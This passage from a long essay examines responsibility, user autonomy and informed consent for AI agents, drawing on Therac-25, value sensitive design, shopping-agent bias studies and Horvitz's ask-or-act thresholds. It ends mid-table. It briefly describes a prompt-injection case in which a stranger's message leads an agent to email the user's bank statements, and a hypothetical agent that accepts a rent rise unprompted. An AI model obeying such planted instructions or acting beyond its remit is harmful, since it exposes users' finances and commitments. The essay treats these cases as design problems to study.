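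The objections also assume that there is a responsible person to look for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while their agent goes on running, or may hide behind shell companies. It recommends giving outsiders and governments a way to hold accountable either the AI or a person or company connected with it. Software cannot step forward in Nissenbaum's sense, so holding it accountable would presumably mean something like shutting it down or taking what it controls. That might prevent further harm without showing who was to blame for the harm already done.

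Evidence can narrow some of these problems more easily than others. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a method for establishing after the fact what caused a harmful outcome among several agents. Following earlier work, it divides the responsibility gap into four: culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who can explain what happened), public accountability (who answers to public bodies) and active responsibility (who takes on the duty to prevent harm). The method aims at culpability and public accountability, which depend on having a record. After the first Therac-25 overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, there was no printed record of the treatment because someone had disabled the printout, and AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible. A log might have shortened that argument, but people would still have had to judge whether AECL was right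 to leave out the safety circuits.

### The nearest human

Blame that should be shared by several people can also fall on one. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

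The operator in Tyler was in that position, whether or not anyone accused her. She had typed the wrong letter and pressed the key that sent a second dose into a man trying to get off the table. Anyone who knew only this would have blamed her. But she could not see or hear the patient, and the display indicated that he had received too little radiation. She appeared to be in control, though all she had was a code she could not interpret and a key to continue.

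An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea covers only half of what such people do. They also continually correct the system's mistakes before anyone notices, so others credit the system with being reliable. If so, a user who cancels three of a shopping agent's odd orders each month makes the agent look more reliable, then gets the blame when they miss a fourth.

Users of agents seem likely to end up in the crumple zone, since the agent acts in their name and an angry shop or colleague will contact them first. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents interacting with people and with each other, reports that both the people and the agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, though the agents did not reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. In the first case, an agent carried out a request, and the paper raises the possibility that the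 agent itself was at fault but does not settle who was. Where agents set off each other's actions, the paper found that responsibility was spread among owners, users and designers and could not be clearly divided. Such an owner has the accountability that Maes thought users should accept, but not the understanding and control that she attached to it.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

This confusion may suit some users, who prefer an agent because it lets them benefit from something they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested this with a game that behavioural scientists often use to measure cheating. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and reported each result, earning one US cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest player would earn about 35 cents on average, while someone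 who always reported a six would earn 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported its own die rolls, and the other three delegated the reporting to a program. The first of these three wrote rules telling the program what number to report for each roll. To train the program, the second chose among the records of an honest player, a player who sometimes cheated and a player who always reported a six. The third set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

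PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, and about 75 percent when they had to write the rules. A press digest from the Russian academy RANEPA (2025) says only 12 to 16 percent of people who delegated were honest. That figure cannot describe those who wrote rules and most likely refers to those who used the dial. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which has the same title as the study, reports more cheating with more ambiguous interfaces, which would put the people who chose training data somewhere in between.

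A person who writes "if I roll a one, report a six" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the program decided how to get there. This explanation fits the order of the results, though the dial may also have confused some people about what the researchers wanted, or led them to think that profit was a legitimate aim. The stakes were a few cents and no identifiable person lost money, but how people play the same game predicts some of their behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

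When an agent misleads someone, blaming only the developer would sometimes let the user off too lightly. "Get me the best price you can" is a normal request to a negotiating agent, but a user might also say it hoping that the agent will lie about a competing offer and preferring not to know.

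## How an agent's design can support or undermine user autonomy

A user who sets an agent to favour profit has at least chosen its goal. Other users know what they want from an agent but don't get it because of its design. This can happen even when the agent is reliable. A mail filter may delete every message that its developer considers unimportant, including some that the user wanted to read.

In the mid-1990s, researchers judged software agents by their competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. Helen Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman called user autonomy an essential complement to that list in *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997). They meant that users act on their own decisions, for their own reasons and goals, as they had written in the outline of a conference workshop, *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum,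 1996).

On this view, an autonomous person sets goals and also determines the means of reaching them. Delegation gives the agent much of the choice of means, but it need not reduce the user's autonomy, because using an agent is itself a choice of means. This holds provided that the user knows roughly what the agent will do and can change or stop it.

Moral philosophy treats autonomy as fundamental to human flourishing and self-development. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, add that autonomy is valuable in itself and is also part of well-being and human dignity. If autonomy were only a way of getting good results, someone whose agent shopped better than they did would have no reason to object to having little say in what it bought.

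### Four ways a design can fail the user

The simplest way a design can undermine autonomy is by leaving out a capability the user needs. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a colleague, whom they call Jim, who welcomed video-conferencing into his office, then found after the first session that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He could not tell whether anyone was watching or listening. He attached an index card to the camera so that he could flip it down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone. A multimedia workstation from a leading American company also had no simple hardware switch for the microphone, so its users could not get a moment of privacy during a call. Jim could fix the problem himself because the equipment was in his office, but a user whose agent runs on the provider's computers usually cannot.

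A system can also have the right function but make it hard to use. Users may have to remember long sequences of key presses or do intricate calculations to get a simple result. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not object to training itself, and accepted that a program for engineering drawings takes longer to learn than one for email. Autonomy suffers when a system requires more training than the user finds reasonable.

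The failure most typical of agents is that users cannot see how they work. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example was a mail or news filter that learns from its user. It may perform very well, but the user cannot see why it deleted some messages or passed over some stories. Some developers had tried to help by having the agent point to an earlier situation in which it had made a similar recommendation. That gives the user a precedent without the rule behind it, so they still cannot judge whether the filter is applying their own principles. Workshop participants discussed a more mundane case, the installer programs on Macintosh computers, which added new files and sometimes moved or deleted old ones without telling the user. This was convenient until something went wrong and nobody knew which files to remove.

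The fourth failure is misrepresentation, as when the text on a software package promises things that the program does not do. The buyer then decides freely but on false information. This failure is harder to see under the later definition in *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003), which describes autonomy as being able to make the plans and choices that one believes will serve one's goals. Deceived buyers also believe that their choice will serve their goals. Friedman's earlier wording, which refers to the person's own reasons and goals, leaves more room to say that the deception reduced their autonomy.

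### The same list for a present-day agent

The agent that buys breakfast for four could fail on every count. Its user may want to avoid a particular shop but have no way to tell the agent this permanently. If the developer responds by adding fifty settings, most people will probably leave them unchanged. When the groceries arrive, the agent may explain that it chose a well-reviewed brand of coffee but not list the brands it rejected or the shops it never checked. If the provider advertises "the best price" when the agent reads only the first page of results from one shop, the provider has misrepresented the product, just as it could with the text on a software box.

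An agent that tidies someone's inbox would do the most damage if its workings were hidden. Suppose it archives a letter from the landlord because the user archived several of the landlord's newsletters. The user never saw the letter, so they will not notice that it is missing. Their priorities may also change, for instance when they start looking for a new flat, and an agent that learned from last year's habits will keep applying them until somebody notices. Friedman and Nissenbaum allowed that people may discover new goals as they use a technology, so a design that supports autonomy has to make it easy to tell the agent that their priorities have changed.

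In 1997 the developer of a filter could often have shown its rules to anyone who asked, but a language model has no such list of rules. It can write an explanation of a choice, but users can't easily tell whether the explanation gives the real reason for the choice. Researchers can get a better answer by giving a model the same choice many times, changing one thing at a time, and counting what it picks.

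### Capability against complexity

Each function a developer adds gives users more control in principle, but also more to learn. The workshop recommended starting people with a small but powerful set of functions and hiding the rest until they need it, for example by asking whether they are novices or experts, or by setting sensible defaults that they can change in a preferences menu. This advice does not settle every case. Softimage, which made software for professional animators, put few constraints on its users. Its program was faster and more flexible as a result, but also easier to crash. Some users would accept crashes to keep that control, while others would give up some of it for a more stable program.

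This trade-off also applies to agents that take instructions in plain English. A user can ask for almost anything in a sentence, but the model then makes the decisions that Kasbah's form left to the owner. The agent becomes easier to use, and the user loses some control.

Usability tests would not detect that loss. Friedman and colleagues distinguish usability from values such as autonomy and privacy, and cite Jakob Nielsen's example of a system that catches fraudulent unemployment benefit claims by asking applicants many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies. People might find the system very easy to use and still object to it.

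Developers can also limit how much an agent does on its own. As Feng and colleagues point out, a capable agent need not have much autonomy. For example, a model that could run someone's whole household budget can still be given a narrow job and a few settings that its user understands.

### Limits on user autonomy

Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted limits on users for the sake of safety, whether those users had malicious intentions or meant well but had poor judgement. They also thought that pursuing a larger goal can mean restraining smaller desires.

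Refusing to help a user send threats is easy to justify. Protecting well-meaning users from themselves is harder to justify, because any developer can describe a restriction that suits the company as being for the user's good. A useful test is whether the user can see the limit. If an agent tells the user that it won't spend more than $200 without a further check, the user can agree to the check or buy the item by hand. If it silently leaves everything over $200 out of its comparison, the user may believe that nothing better exists.

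Standardisation is the other limit they discussed. It can remove options that matter to someone, but it gives people more control overall by saving them from relearning an interface whenever they change systems. One workshop participant, Mark Rosenstein, described software for teaching US Navy technicians to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them understood the plant quite well. The Navy was unhappy with the prototype and insisted that "there will be no free-form light-offs", because people rotate through these jobs and a fixed procedure is easier to follow under stress. But a technician who knows only the procedure will be worse off when a part breaks. Shopping agents raise a milder version of this problem. A common checkout process for all shops would be easier to supervise but might not allow an unusual request that one shop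 would have granted.

### Whose preferences a buying agent follows

Friedman wrote in *Agents of Value* that agents, human or technological, must in some meaningful way understand and account for what matters in life to the people they act for. Recent experiments show that language models fall far short of this, even when buying a stapler.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation online shop. It showed eight products from one category in two rows of four, using Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. An agent received a picture of the page and an instruction to pick something good for a typical person, since the shopper had no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers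 of reviews, and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so any systematic difference in what the agent bought was due to these changes.

They ran the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fitted a standard model of choice to the results. It gives each feature of a listing a coefficient β. If a product had a chance p of selection before it gained the feature, its new chance is

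p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

The table gives the new chance for a product that started at 10 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a coefficient of 1.06, which raises that chance to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or about 24 percent.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
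| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models picked cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products more often, as a sensible shopper would. But they also responded to a product's position on the page. If all eight products were identical, each should be chosen about 12.5 percent of the time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and a product in either the second or third column of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left corner, with an estimated share of about 37 percent. For both models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset a price increase of only about 17 percent.

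A stapler's position in the top left corner of a page is not a reason to want it. Although the experiment's instructions required the agent to explain each purchase, the user could hardly discover the influence of position from one explanation, because the pattern appears only when someone reshuffles the page and repeats the purchase hundreds of times. As with the hidden mail filter, the user doesn't know the rule, but here the developer may not know it either.

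Shoppers who give no instructions still have preferences that an agent can override. For example, people who say nothing about price would usually like the cheaper of two identical products. In tests where one of several identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9 percent of the time. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better product in 28.7 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1 percent. Older models did worse on these tests, which suggests that developers can reduce these mistakes. When the researchers stated a budget, a colour or a brand, the models did much better, and the newest ones made almost no errors.

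An update can also change an agent's choices without any decision by the user. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top row, and sales moved between products although the shop had changed nothing. A user who had learned what to expect from the preview would have had to learn again with the new version.

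When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, products at the top of the page kept their advantage. The effect also survived when they replaced the picture of the page with a plain text list. Telling the models to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but position still had some effect. A provider that offered a box marked "ignore the order of results" would therefore be misrepresenting a control that hardly works, and users who ticked it would trust their agent more without having more reason to. Developers could instead shuffle the results before the model reads them, so that no seller gains from its place on the page, although chance would still decide some purchases.

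### Sellers, advertisers and fast replies

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues gave another model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying agent, the new text made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the gains were large, such as 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. A better description may help a buyer see that a product suits them, but the rewrite did not improve the mousepad itself.

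Advertising influences agents less directly, through position. All three models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag, but advertisers often pay for a better position, and the label comes with it. If an advertisement moves a product from the bottom row to the top, the coefficients imply that, even after the penalty for the label, its odds of selection rise by a factor of about 3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 2.2 with GPT-4.1, but hardly at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large effect of the "Overall Pick" tag also gives shops a reason to sell promotion under names that agents treat as recommendations.

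These tests cover tags on a shop's page, not agents whose own provider takes money to favour a seller. Such payments would be worse for the user, who relies on the agent to check the shop's claims. A human broker who secretly took them would normally breach a duty of loyalty to the client.

When sellers also use agents, a customer's agent may favour the fastest seller over the best one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. For example, a customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and ask the restaurant's agent whether it has free parking. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market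 grew. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as good quality.

Kasbah's agents also took the first acceptable offer, but only because of a rule that Chavez and Maes could easily have changed. In the Microsoft market, the bias toward the first offer appeared in the models' behaviour, and a business with mediocre food would benefit from it if its server replied quickly. A developer could make the agent wait for several offers before comparing them, but waiting alone will not help if the model still prefers whichever offer arrived first.

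These findings come from simulated shops and 2025 models. The first experiment had no separate product pages to read, and the researchers did not test human shoppers the same way. People also favour the top of a list and trust endorsements, so a careless shopper might do no better by hand. But a popular agent may apply the same habit to everyone who uses it, whereas people's habits vary. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit in 45 percent of fitness watch trials, against about 25 percent for the other two models, and some stapler brands never sold. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish profiles of how strongly each agent responds to position, price and tags. These would show an agent's overall tendencies without requiring anyone to understand how the model works internally.

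### When the system shapes the user's goals

The framework assumes that people have their own goals against which to judge an agent, but they get some of those goals from the software. If an agent helps to form a goal, its success in serving that goal proves little. For example, someone whose agent has bought the same coffee for a year may come to like it, and from then on the agent follows their preferences exactly. A program rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding what people like or by changing what they like, and the number of clicks is not enough to tell which it did.

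Friedman and Nissenbaum anticipated part of this objection. Under their definition, people can be autonomous even if they discover goals through a technology or society influences what they want. Laitinen and Sahlgren go further and treat relations with others as part of autonomy. In their account, people are born with only the potential for autonomy and need recognition from others to develop it. Outside influence alone therefore cannot disqualify a goal as a person's own, or nobody would have any.

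On this account, a person becomes less autonomous when something other than the person governs what they think and do. Manipulation and coercion are the obvious cases. Following Kant, the account also includes blind obedience to authority, acting on whims without caring whether one should, and choosing arbitrarily without considered reasons. Someone whose agent buys their coffee has a goal of their own if they have tried a few kinds and settled on one, even if the agent introduced them to it. If they drink it only because it keeps arriving, their claim to have chosen it is weaker. A developer can influence which happens, for instance by having the agent occasionally mention an alternative and explain why it keeps buying the usual one.

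This reply does not fully remove the difficulty, because a system that shapes people's tastes may also shape the reasons they give for them. Parents and friends do this too, but they do not usually test what works on millions of people. Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's features make some values easier to support than others, that its actual use depends on people's goals, and that developers then redesign it in response to that use. If so, no single test before release can establish that an agent supports autonomy, and somebody has to check again after people have used it for a while.

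Kant's standard is also very demanding. Few people have considered reasons for their choice of toothpaste, so an agent that chooses it for them takes away little autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that the importance of an interference depends on what is at stake and borrow Charles Taylor's contrast between restrictions on religion and having to stop at a red light. An agent that decides which news its user reads, or which relatives' messages reach them, needs much closer scrutiny than one that buys their toothpaste.

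## Informed consent as a design requirement

An agent that decides which relatives' messages reach its user should at least have that user's consent. But consent is worth little if the user clicked a button without knowing what it allowed. Batya Friedman and her colleagues worked out what software must do for such a click to count as informed consent, starting with browser cookies, which are much simpler than agents. Their study was also an early trial of value sensitive design, a method that treats values such as autonomy and privacy as requirements from the start. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates the method's beginnings to the mid-1990s and lists implantable medical devices among its later uses.

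### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning (*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, 2006) define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, though they concentrate on moral values. Their method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers return to each one when another produces new findings.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out which values are at stake and whom the system affects, including people who never use it. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often thought about doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers but gave little attention to patients' privacy. In an empirical investigation, designers find out what people understand, how they weigh one value against another, and whether they do what they say they do. In a technical investigation, they examine what a mechanism makes easy or hard. For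 example, blurring the video link to an office protects the person working there but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in. Designers can also build a new mechanism to support a value.

For an agent that handles mail, the conceptual work would also consider the people who write to the user. The empirical work might test whether users realise that the agent can send messages as well as read them, and the technical work would determine whether the mail service can allow one without the other.

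### What browsers got wrong about cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores through the browser and reads back later to recognise a returning visitor. Some cookies belong to a different site from the one the user is visiting, often an advertiser's. In *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), Millett, Friedman and Felten set out criteria for informed consent online and used them to judge five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995.

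One set of criteria for informed consent comes partly from the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for protecting people who take part in research. Being informed requires disclosure (the person receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms) and comprehension (they interpret it correctly). Consent requires voluntariness (nobody controls or coerces the choice), competence (the person has the mental, emotional and physical capability to make it) and agreement (they have a reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and to withdraw later).

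According to the University of Washington slides *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), Netscape 1.1 accepted cookies invisibly in April 1995 and had no setting to stop them. A year later users could decline cookies one by one, and in 1997 they could turn them off altogether. Yet every version accepted all cookies by default, so someone who installed a browser in 1999 and changed nothing had the same experience as a user in 1995. The researchers found six remaining problems.

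| Problem in the browsers | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The cookie notice did not explain what the information was for or how it might help or harm the user | Add fields for purpose, benefits and risks |
| Users had to go through at least three levels of menus to change the default | Put the setting near the top, under a heading such as "Privacy and Security" |
| Internet Explorer users had to refuse other sites' cookies one at a time | Offer one clearly labelled option to refuse them all |
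| Users could not control how long a cookie stayed | Let them delete it or change its expiry date |
| Browsers accepted all cookies by default | Find a default that preserves consent without too many questions, probably different for novices and experts |
| Browsers did not alert users when a site used a cookie, as opposed to storing one | None |

The slides have only question marks beside the last problem. A browser can detect a cookie going back to a site, but not what the site then does with the information. The notice with three extra fields has a similar weakness, because only the site can fill them in truthfully. P3P, a standard for machine-readable privacy policies, was an attempt to get sites to supply such information. The researchers concluded that the browser could not provide some remedies, and that designing for a value from the start is much easier than adding it afterwards.

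### The Mozilla sidebar

Friedman, Howe and Felten then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, and reported the redesign in 2002. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, a sidebar beside the web page gained an entry each time a site set a cookie, coloured red if the cookie belonged to a different site and green otherwise. Users could ignore the list or click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

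Early versions supported consent but were less usable as a result. Tests with users led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Someone who must answer many trivial questions may have stopped paying attention by the time an important one appears. If the questions become intolerable, people accept or decline everything automatically, and their answers no longer express a decision.

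The sidebar avoided this by never requiring an answer. But it listed a cookie only after the cookie had been set, so it did more to help people withdraw consent than to help them give it. Notice after the fact is acceptable for a cookie, which the user can delete, but it would not help with an agent's bank transfer.

### Connecting an agent to a mailbox and a bank account

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent can read and change things in the accounts that users connect to it. A user might connect a mailbox and a bank account to such an agent on a screen that asks for permission to read and send email, view the bank account and make payments.

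That wording discloses what the agent can access. The Washington slides also call for disclosing who will have access to the information, how long they will keep it, what they will use it for and how they will protect the person's identity. For a cookie, this information might cover one website and its advertisers, but an agent's user also needs to know about the provider and any shop or outside tool the agent passes part of a message to.

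Whether consent is voluntary depends on the alternatives. The slides describe a less obvious form of coercion, in which people have only one reasonable way to get a service they need. An employee whose company accepts expense claims only through an agent has little choice about connecting a mailbox. A provider that demands access to the whole mailbox to find one flight confirmation puts milder pressure on its users, because they can still look for the message themselves.

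Competence to consent is a difficult requirement because an agent that pays bills might be most useful to someone whose memory is failing, who may also be least able to judge the risks. Friedman and colleagues recommend that designers involve representatives of such groups, or advocates if that is impossible. This may produce a better permission screen, but the user, or someone with the authority to act for them, still has to decide whether to consent.

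Users must be able to withdraw their consent. *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,109 people each saw one of 12 versions of a cookie consent notice while doing a shopping task on a prototype site. The version that best met several design objectives blocked the page until the visitor chose, showed the options directly and kept a permanent button for changing the decision. An agent's provider could do the same by requiring a choice once, when the user connects the account, and keeping a visible way to disconnect it afterwards. Disconnecting would stop the agent from reading more mail but would not recall a message it had already sent.

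The requirement of minimal distraction rules out asking users before every message and payment, since people pay less attention to a prompt each time they see it. The consent screen at the start therefore has to provide much of the protection, and its effectiveness depends heavily on whether users understand it.

### When nobody can list what the agent will do

A website can explain how it will use a cookie before setting it, but an agent's use of a mailbox depends on requests the user has not yet made and messages nobody has yet written. Suppose a user connects a mailbox so that an agent can chase a refund, and also tells it to keep on top of the inbox. Two weeks later, the landlord emails to propose a higher rent, and the agent accepts. The user understood every word on the permission screen, and "send email" was an accurate description, but no one could have expected the screen to mention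 the rent.

*Model for Informed Consent Online*, a summary for designers, advises describing choices by their potential effects rather than by technical mechanisms. "Can agree to things in your name" is a better warning than "can send email", but it is so broad that users learn little about what to expect.

The provider can instead narrow the permission until the screen can describe its effects in full. If the agent may only write drafts for the user to send, it cannot accept the rent, whatever arrives in the inbox. Permission to pay three named companies up to $100 a month each is similarly easy to understand, because the user agrees to a limit and need not foresee every payment. The drawback is that the agent can do less, so it could not, for example, pay a plumber in an emergency without asking the user first.

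Narrow permissions can still be risky together. An agent that can only view a bank account is fairly easy to understand, and so is one that can only send email. If one agent has both permissions, hidden instructions in a stranger's message might lead it to email the user's bank statements to the stranger. The user would not learn this from two accurate consent screens shown a month apart, so the second screen has to describe what the permissions allow together.

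The user also needs to know what enforces a limit. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) points out that programmers can build values into traditional software as fixed rules, whereas language models represent them probabilistically, as patterns learned from data. If the mail service blocks the agent from sending anything, the limit holds every time. If the model is only instructed to ask before sending mail, the limit will hold most of the time, perhaps nearly always. A permission screen that presents such an instruction as a block gives the user false information, so it fails the disclosure requirement of informed consent, however well the user understands the screen.

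### Whose values, and in what order

The method gives designers no rule for ranking conflicting values. Friedman and colleagues ask whether a moral value such as privacy should outweigh an aesthetic preference, and leave the question to the conceptual investigation. They describe an office notification service in which a worker's wish for privacy overrides colleagues' wish to know what that worker is doing. Another team could follow the method just as carefully and put the colleagues' wish first.

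They reply that designers should usually treat a conflict between two values as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between them, and that when a design must sacrifice one, the people affected should discuss it. The Mozilla sidebar supports the first part, since consent and convenience seemed to conflict until the team found a way to provide a fair amount of both. But sometimes no such design exists. An agent either reads a friend's confidential letter or does not, and the friend will not be present to discuss it when the user decides.

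The method's ethical basis is also unclear. Brey (2009) places it within computer science rather than ethics. Friedman and colleagues draw on theories of duty, consequences and virtue without choosing among them, although these can disagree, for instance about deceiving a user for the user's own good. They also hold that some values are universal, and give the example of Inuit families living in igloos, whose conventions protect some forms of privacy without separate rooms. They present universality as an empirical claim and accept that facts alone do not show what people ought to do. So even if everyone values privacy, it does not follow that designers should put it first. Still, designers who disagree about moral theory can agree that a cookie notice should state its purpose, and much of the method's practical work involves decisions of this kind.

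Another worry is that designers end up speaking for everyone else. Friedman and colleagues supply a table of common values, including privacy, trust and informed consent, and call it a prompt for thought rather than a complete list. In UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow, their team separated the values it openly supported, such as fairness and democracy, from those that residents might hold. Residents could choose which results to compare, such as the loss of rural land or the use of public transport. This gave them a good deal of say, though the team still decided which results the program could calculate.

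### The method applied to an agent

Several recent studies have applied the method to language models. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) examines how AI might help or hinder people when they pray. In *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026), participants judged the instructions that providers give chatbots before a conversation starts, and picked up to five important values for each topic from a list of thirteen. People choosing from a list are less likely to bring up anything missing from it.

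*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a list of values can miss. The researchers studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to assign one main value to each of 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. They took twelve values from Friedman's list and added nine, among them dependability and affordability, after reading a sample of posts. The nine additions accounted for 60 percent of the posts. This is partly because Friedman and colleagues deliberately kept ease of use and recovery from errors separate from moral values, but a team using only the original list would have had no good place for many of the users' main concerns.

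On consent, the posts resemble the cookie study. The agent supported the value at stake in 54.6 percent of all posts, but in only 44.4 percent of those about what it could access, a category that includes values such as security and privacy. Posts about risk more often described access that users had granted, usually at installation, than harm they had suffered. One user complained that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone who found the computer's network address take control of the computer. Like the browsers of 1999, OpenClaw started with the widest permission and left users to find the setting to narrow it. Ma and colleagues recommend a narrow default that users can widen, with a description of what the agent may access shown when they do, though they note that the posts don't show this would have prevented an incident.

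Ma and colleagues also found users whom the agent asked for permission too often or in the wrong place. One person's computer kept requesting permission for things they had just told it to do. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. The researchers want an approval to last within the scope the user gave it, and requests to arrive through the chat app the user already has open. Users need to be able to withdraw a lasting approval for as long as it applies, or it will satisfy minimal distraction but weaken agreement.

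The percentages are shares of posts, not people, and the posts came from early adopters with something to say, all of them users or would-be users. Someone whose private message OpenClaw read on a friend's computer had no reason to post about it and may never have known. Such evidence therefore leaves out the people designers are most likely to have to speak for.

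## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent that asks about everything is a nuisance, but one that never asks may accept a higher rent on its user's behalf, so developers have to decide which steps it should ask about. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to decide this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and thought programs could combine automation with direct manipulation.

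### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's test program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred a program to do less but do it correctly.

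The best choice depends on the probability p that the agent has read the user's goal correctly, and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose an agent finds a half-price coffee machine that its user may have been hinting at, in a shop that accepts no returns. Buying the machine is worth 10 if the user wants it and costs 90 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of buying is

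10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

The average gain from buying is above zero only when p is greater than 0.90. An agent that is 80 percent sure should not buy the machine, since buying would lose 10 on average. In general, if acting rightly gains B and acting wrongly loses L, the agent should act when p is above L / (B + L).

Now let the agent ask, at a cost of 1 for the interruption, and assume that the user always gives the right answer. If the user wants the machine, the result is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If not, the agent buys nothing and the result is −1. The expected value of asking is therefore

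9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.10. Buying without asking beats asking when 100p − 90 is greater than 10p − 1, or when p is above 89/90 (about 0.989). The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.10 and about 0.989. At p = 0.95, for example, buying is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 8.5.

If c is the burden of a question, the lower threshold is c / B and the upper one is 1 − c / L. The upper threshold means that the agent should ask rather than act whenever the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)L, is greater than c. Horvitz scaled his values from zero to one and graphed the options as lines, but this rescaling does not move the thresholds. LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

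### The price of a question

Questions are more disruptive at some moments than at others. If the user is busy and an interruption counts as a loss of 5, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.50 and about 0.944. If the loss is 9 or more, it should never ask. So a developer who sets this loss very high gets an agent that lets more opportunities pass but also spends money on weaker evidence. Horvitz tried to make questions less disruptive by timing them well. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, and if the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared.

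An agent's questions add to the work of delegating. Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis, in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), drew on research into how managers delegate work. Someone who delegates has to explain the task, decide how far to trust whoever does it, and check the result, and may reasonably decide it is easier to do the job alone. In the example, an agent that asks five questions about the coffee machine has used up half of what the purchase was worth.

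*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an "interruption budget", a limit on how many questions it can ask in a session, and considers how demanding and how justified each question is. The limit applies only to discretionary questions, so compulsory approvals can fall outside it. If it covered all questions, an agent could use them up on brands of jam and have none left when a subscription box appeared.

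The thresholds also assume that users catch all of the agent's mistakes and that the agent estimates p correctly. But users sometimes approve things they should have refused, and the agent's estimate may be wrong. If users caught only half of the agent's mistakes, asking about the coffee machine would be worth 55p − 46, and the agent should ask only when p is between about 0.84 and 0.98. Below that range, it should do nothing rather than ask. An agent that puts p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.95 will buy without asking and give up 3.5 on average by not asking.

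### What makes a mistake costly

If the gain from acting correctly stays at 10 and asking a question subtracts 1, the thresholds change with the loss from a mistake as follows. The losses from mistakes are illustrative.

| Mistake | Loss | Act, if asking is impossible, above | Ask between |
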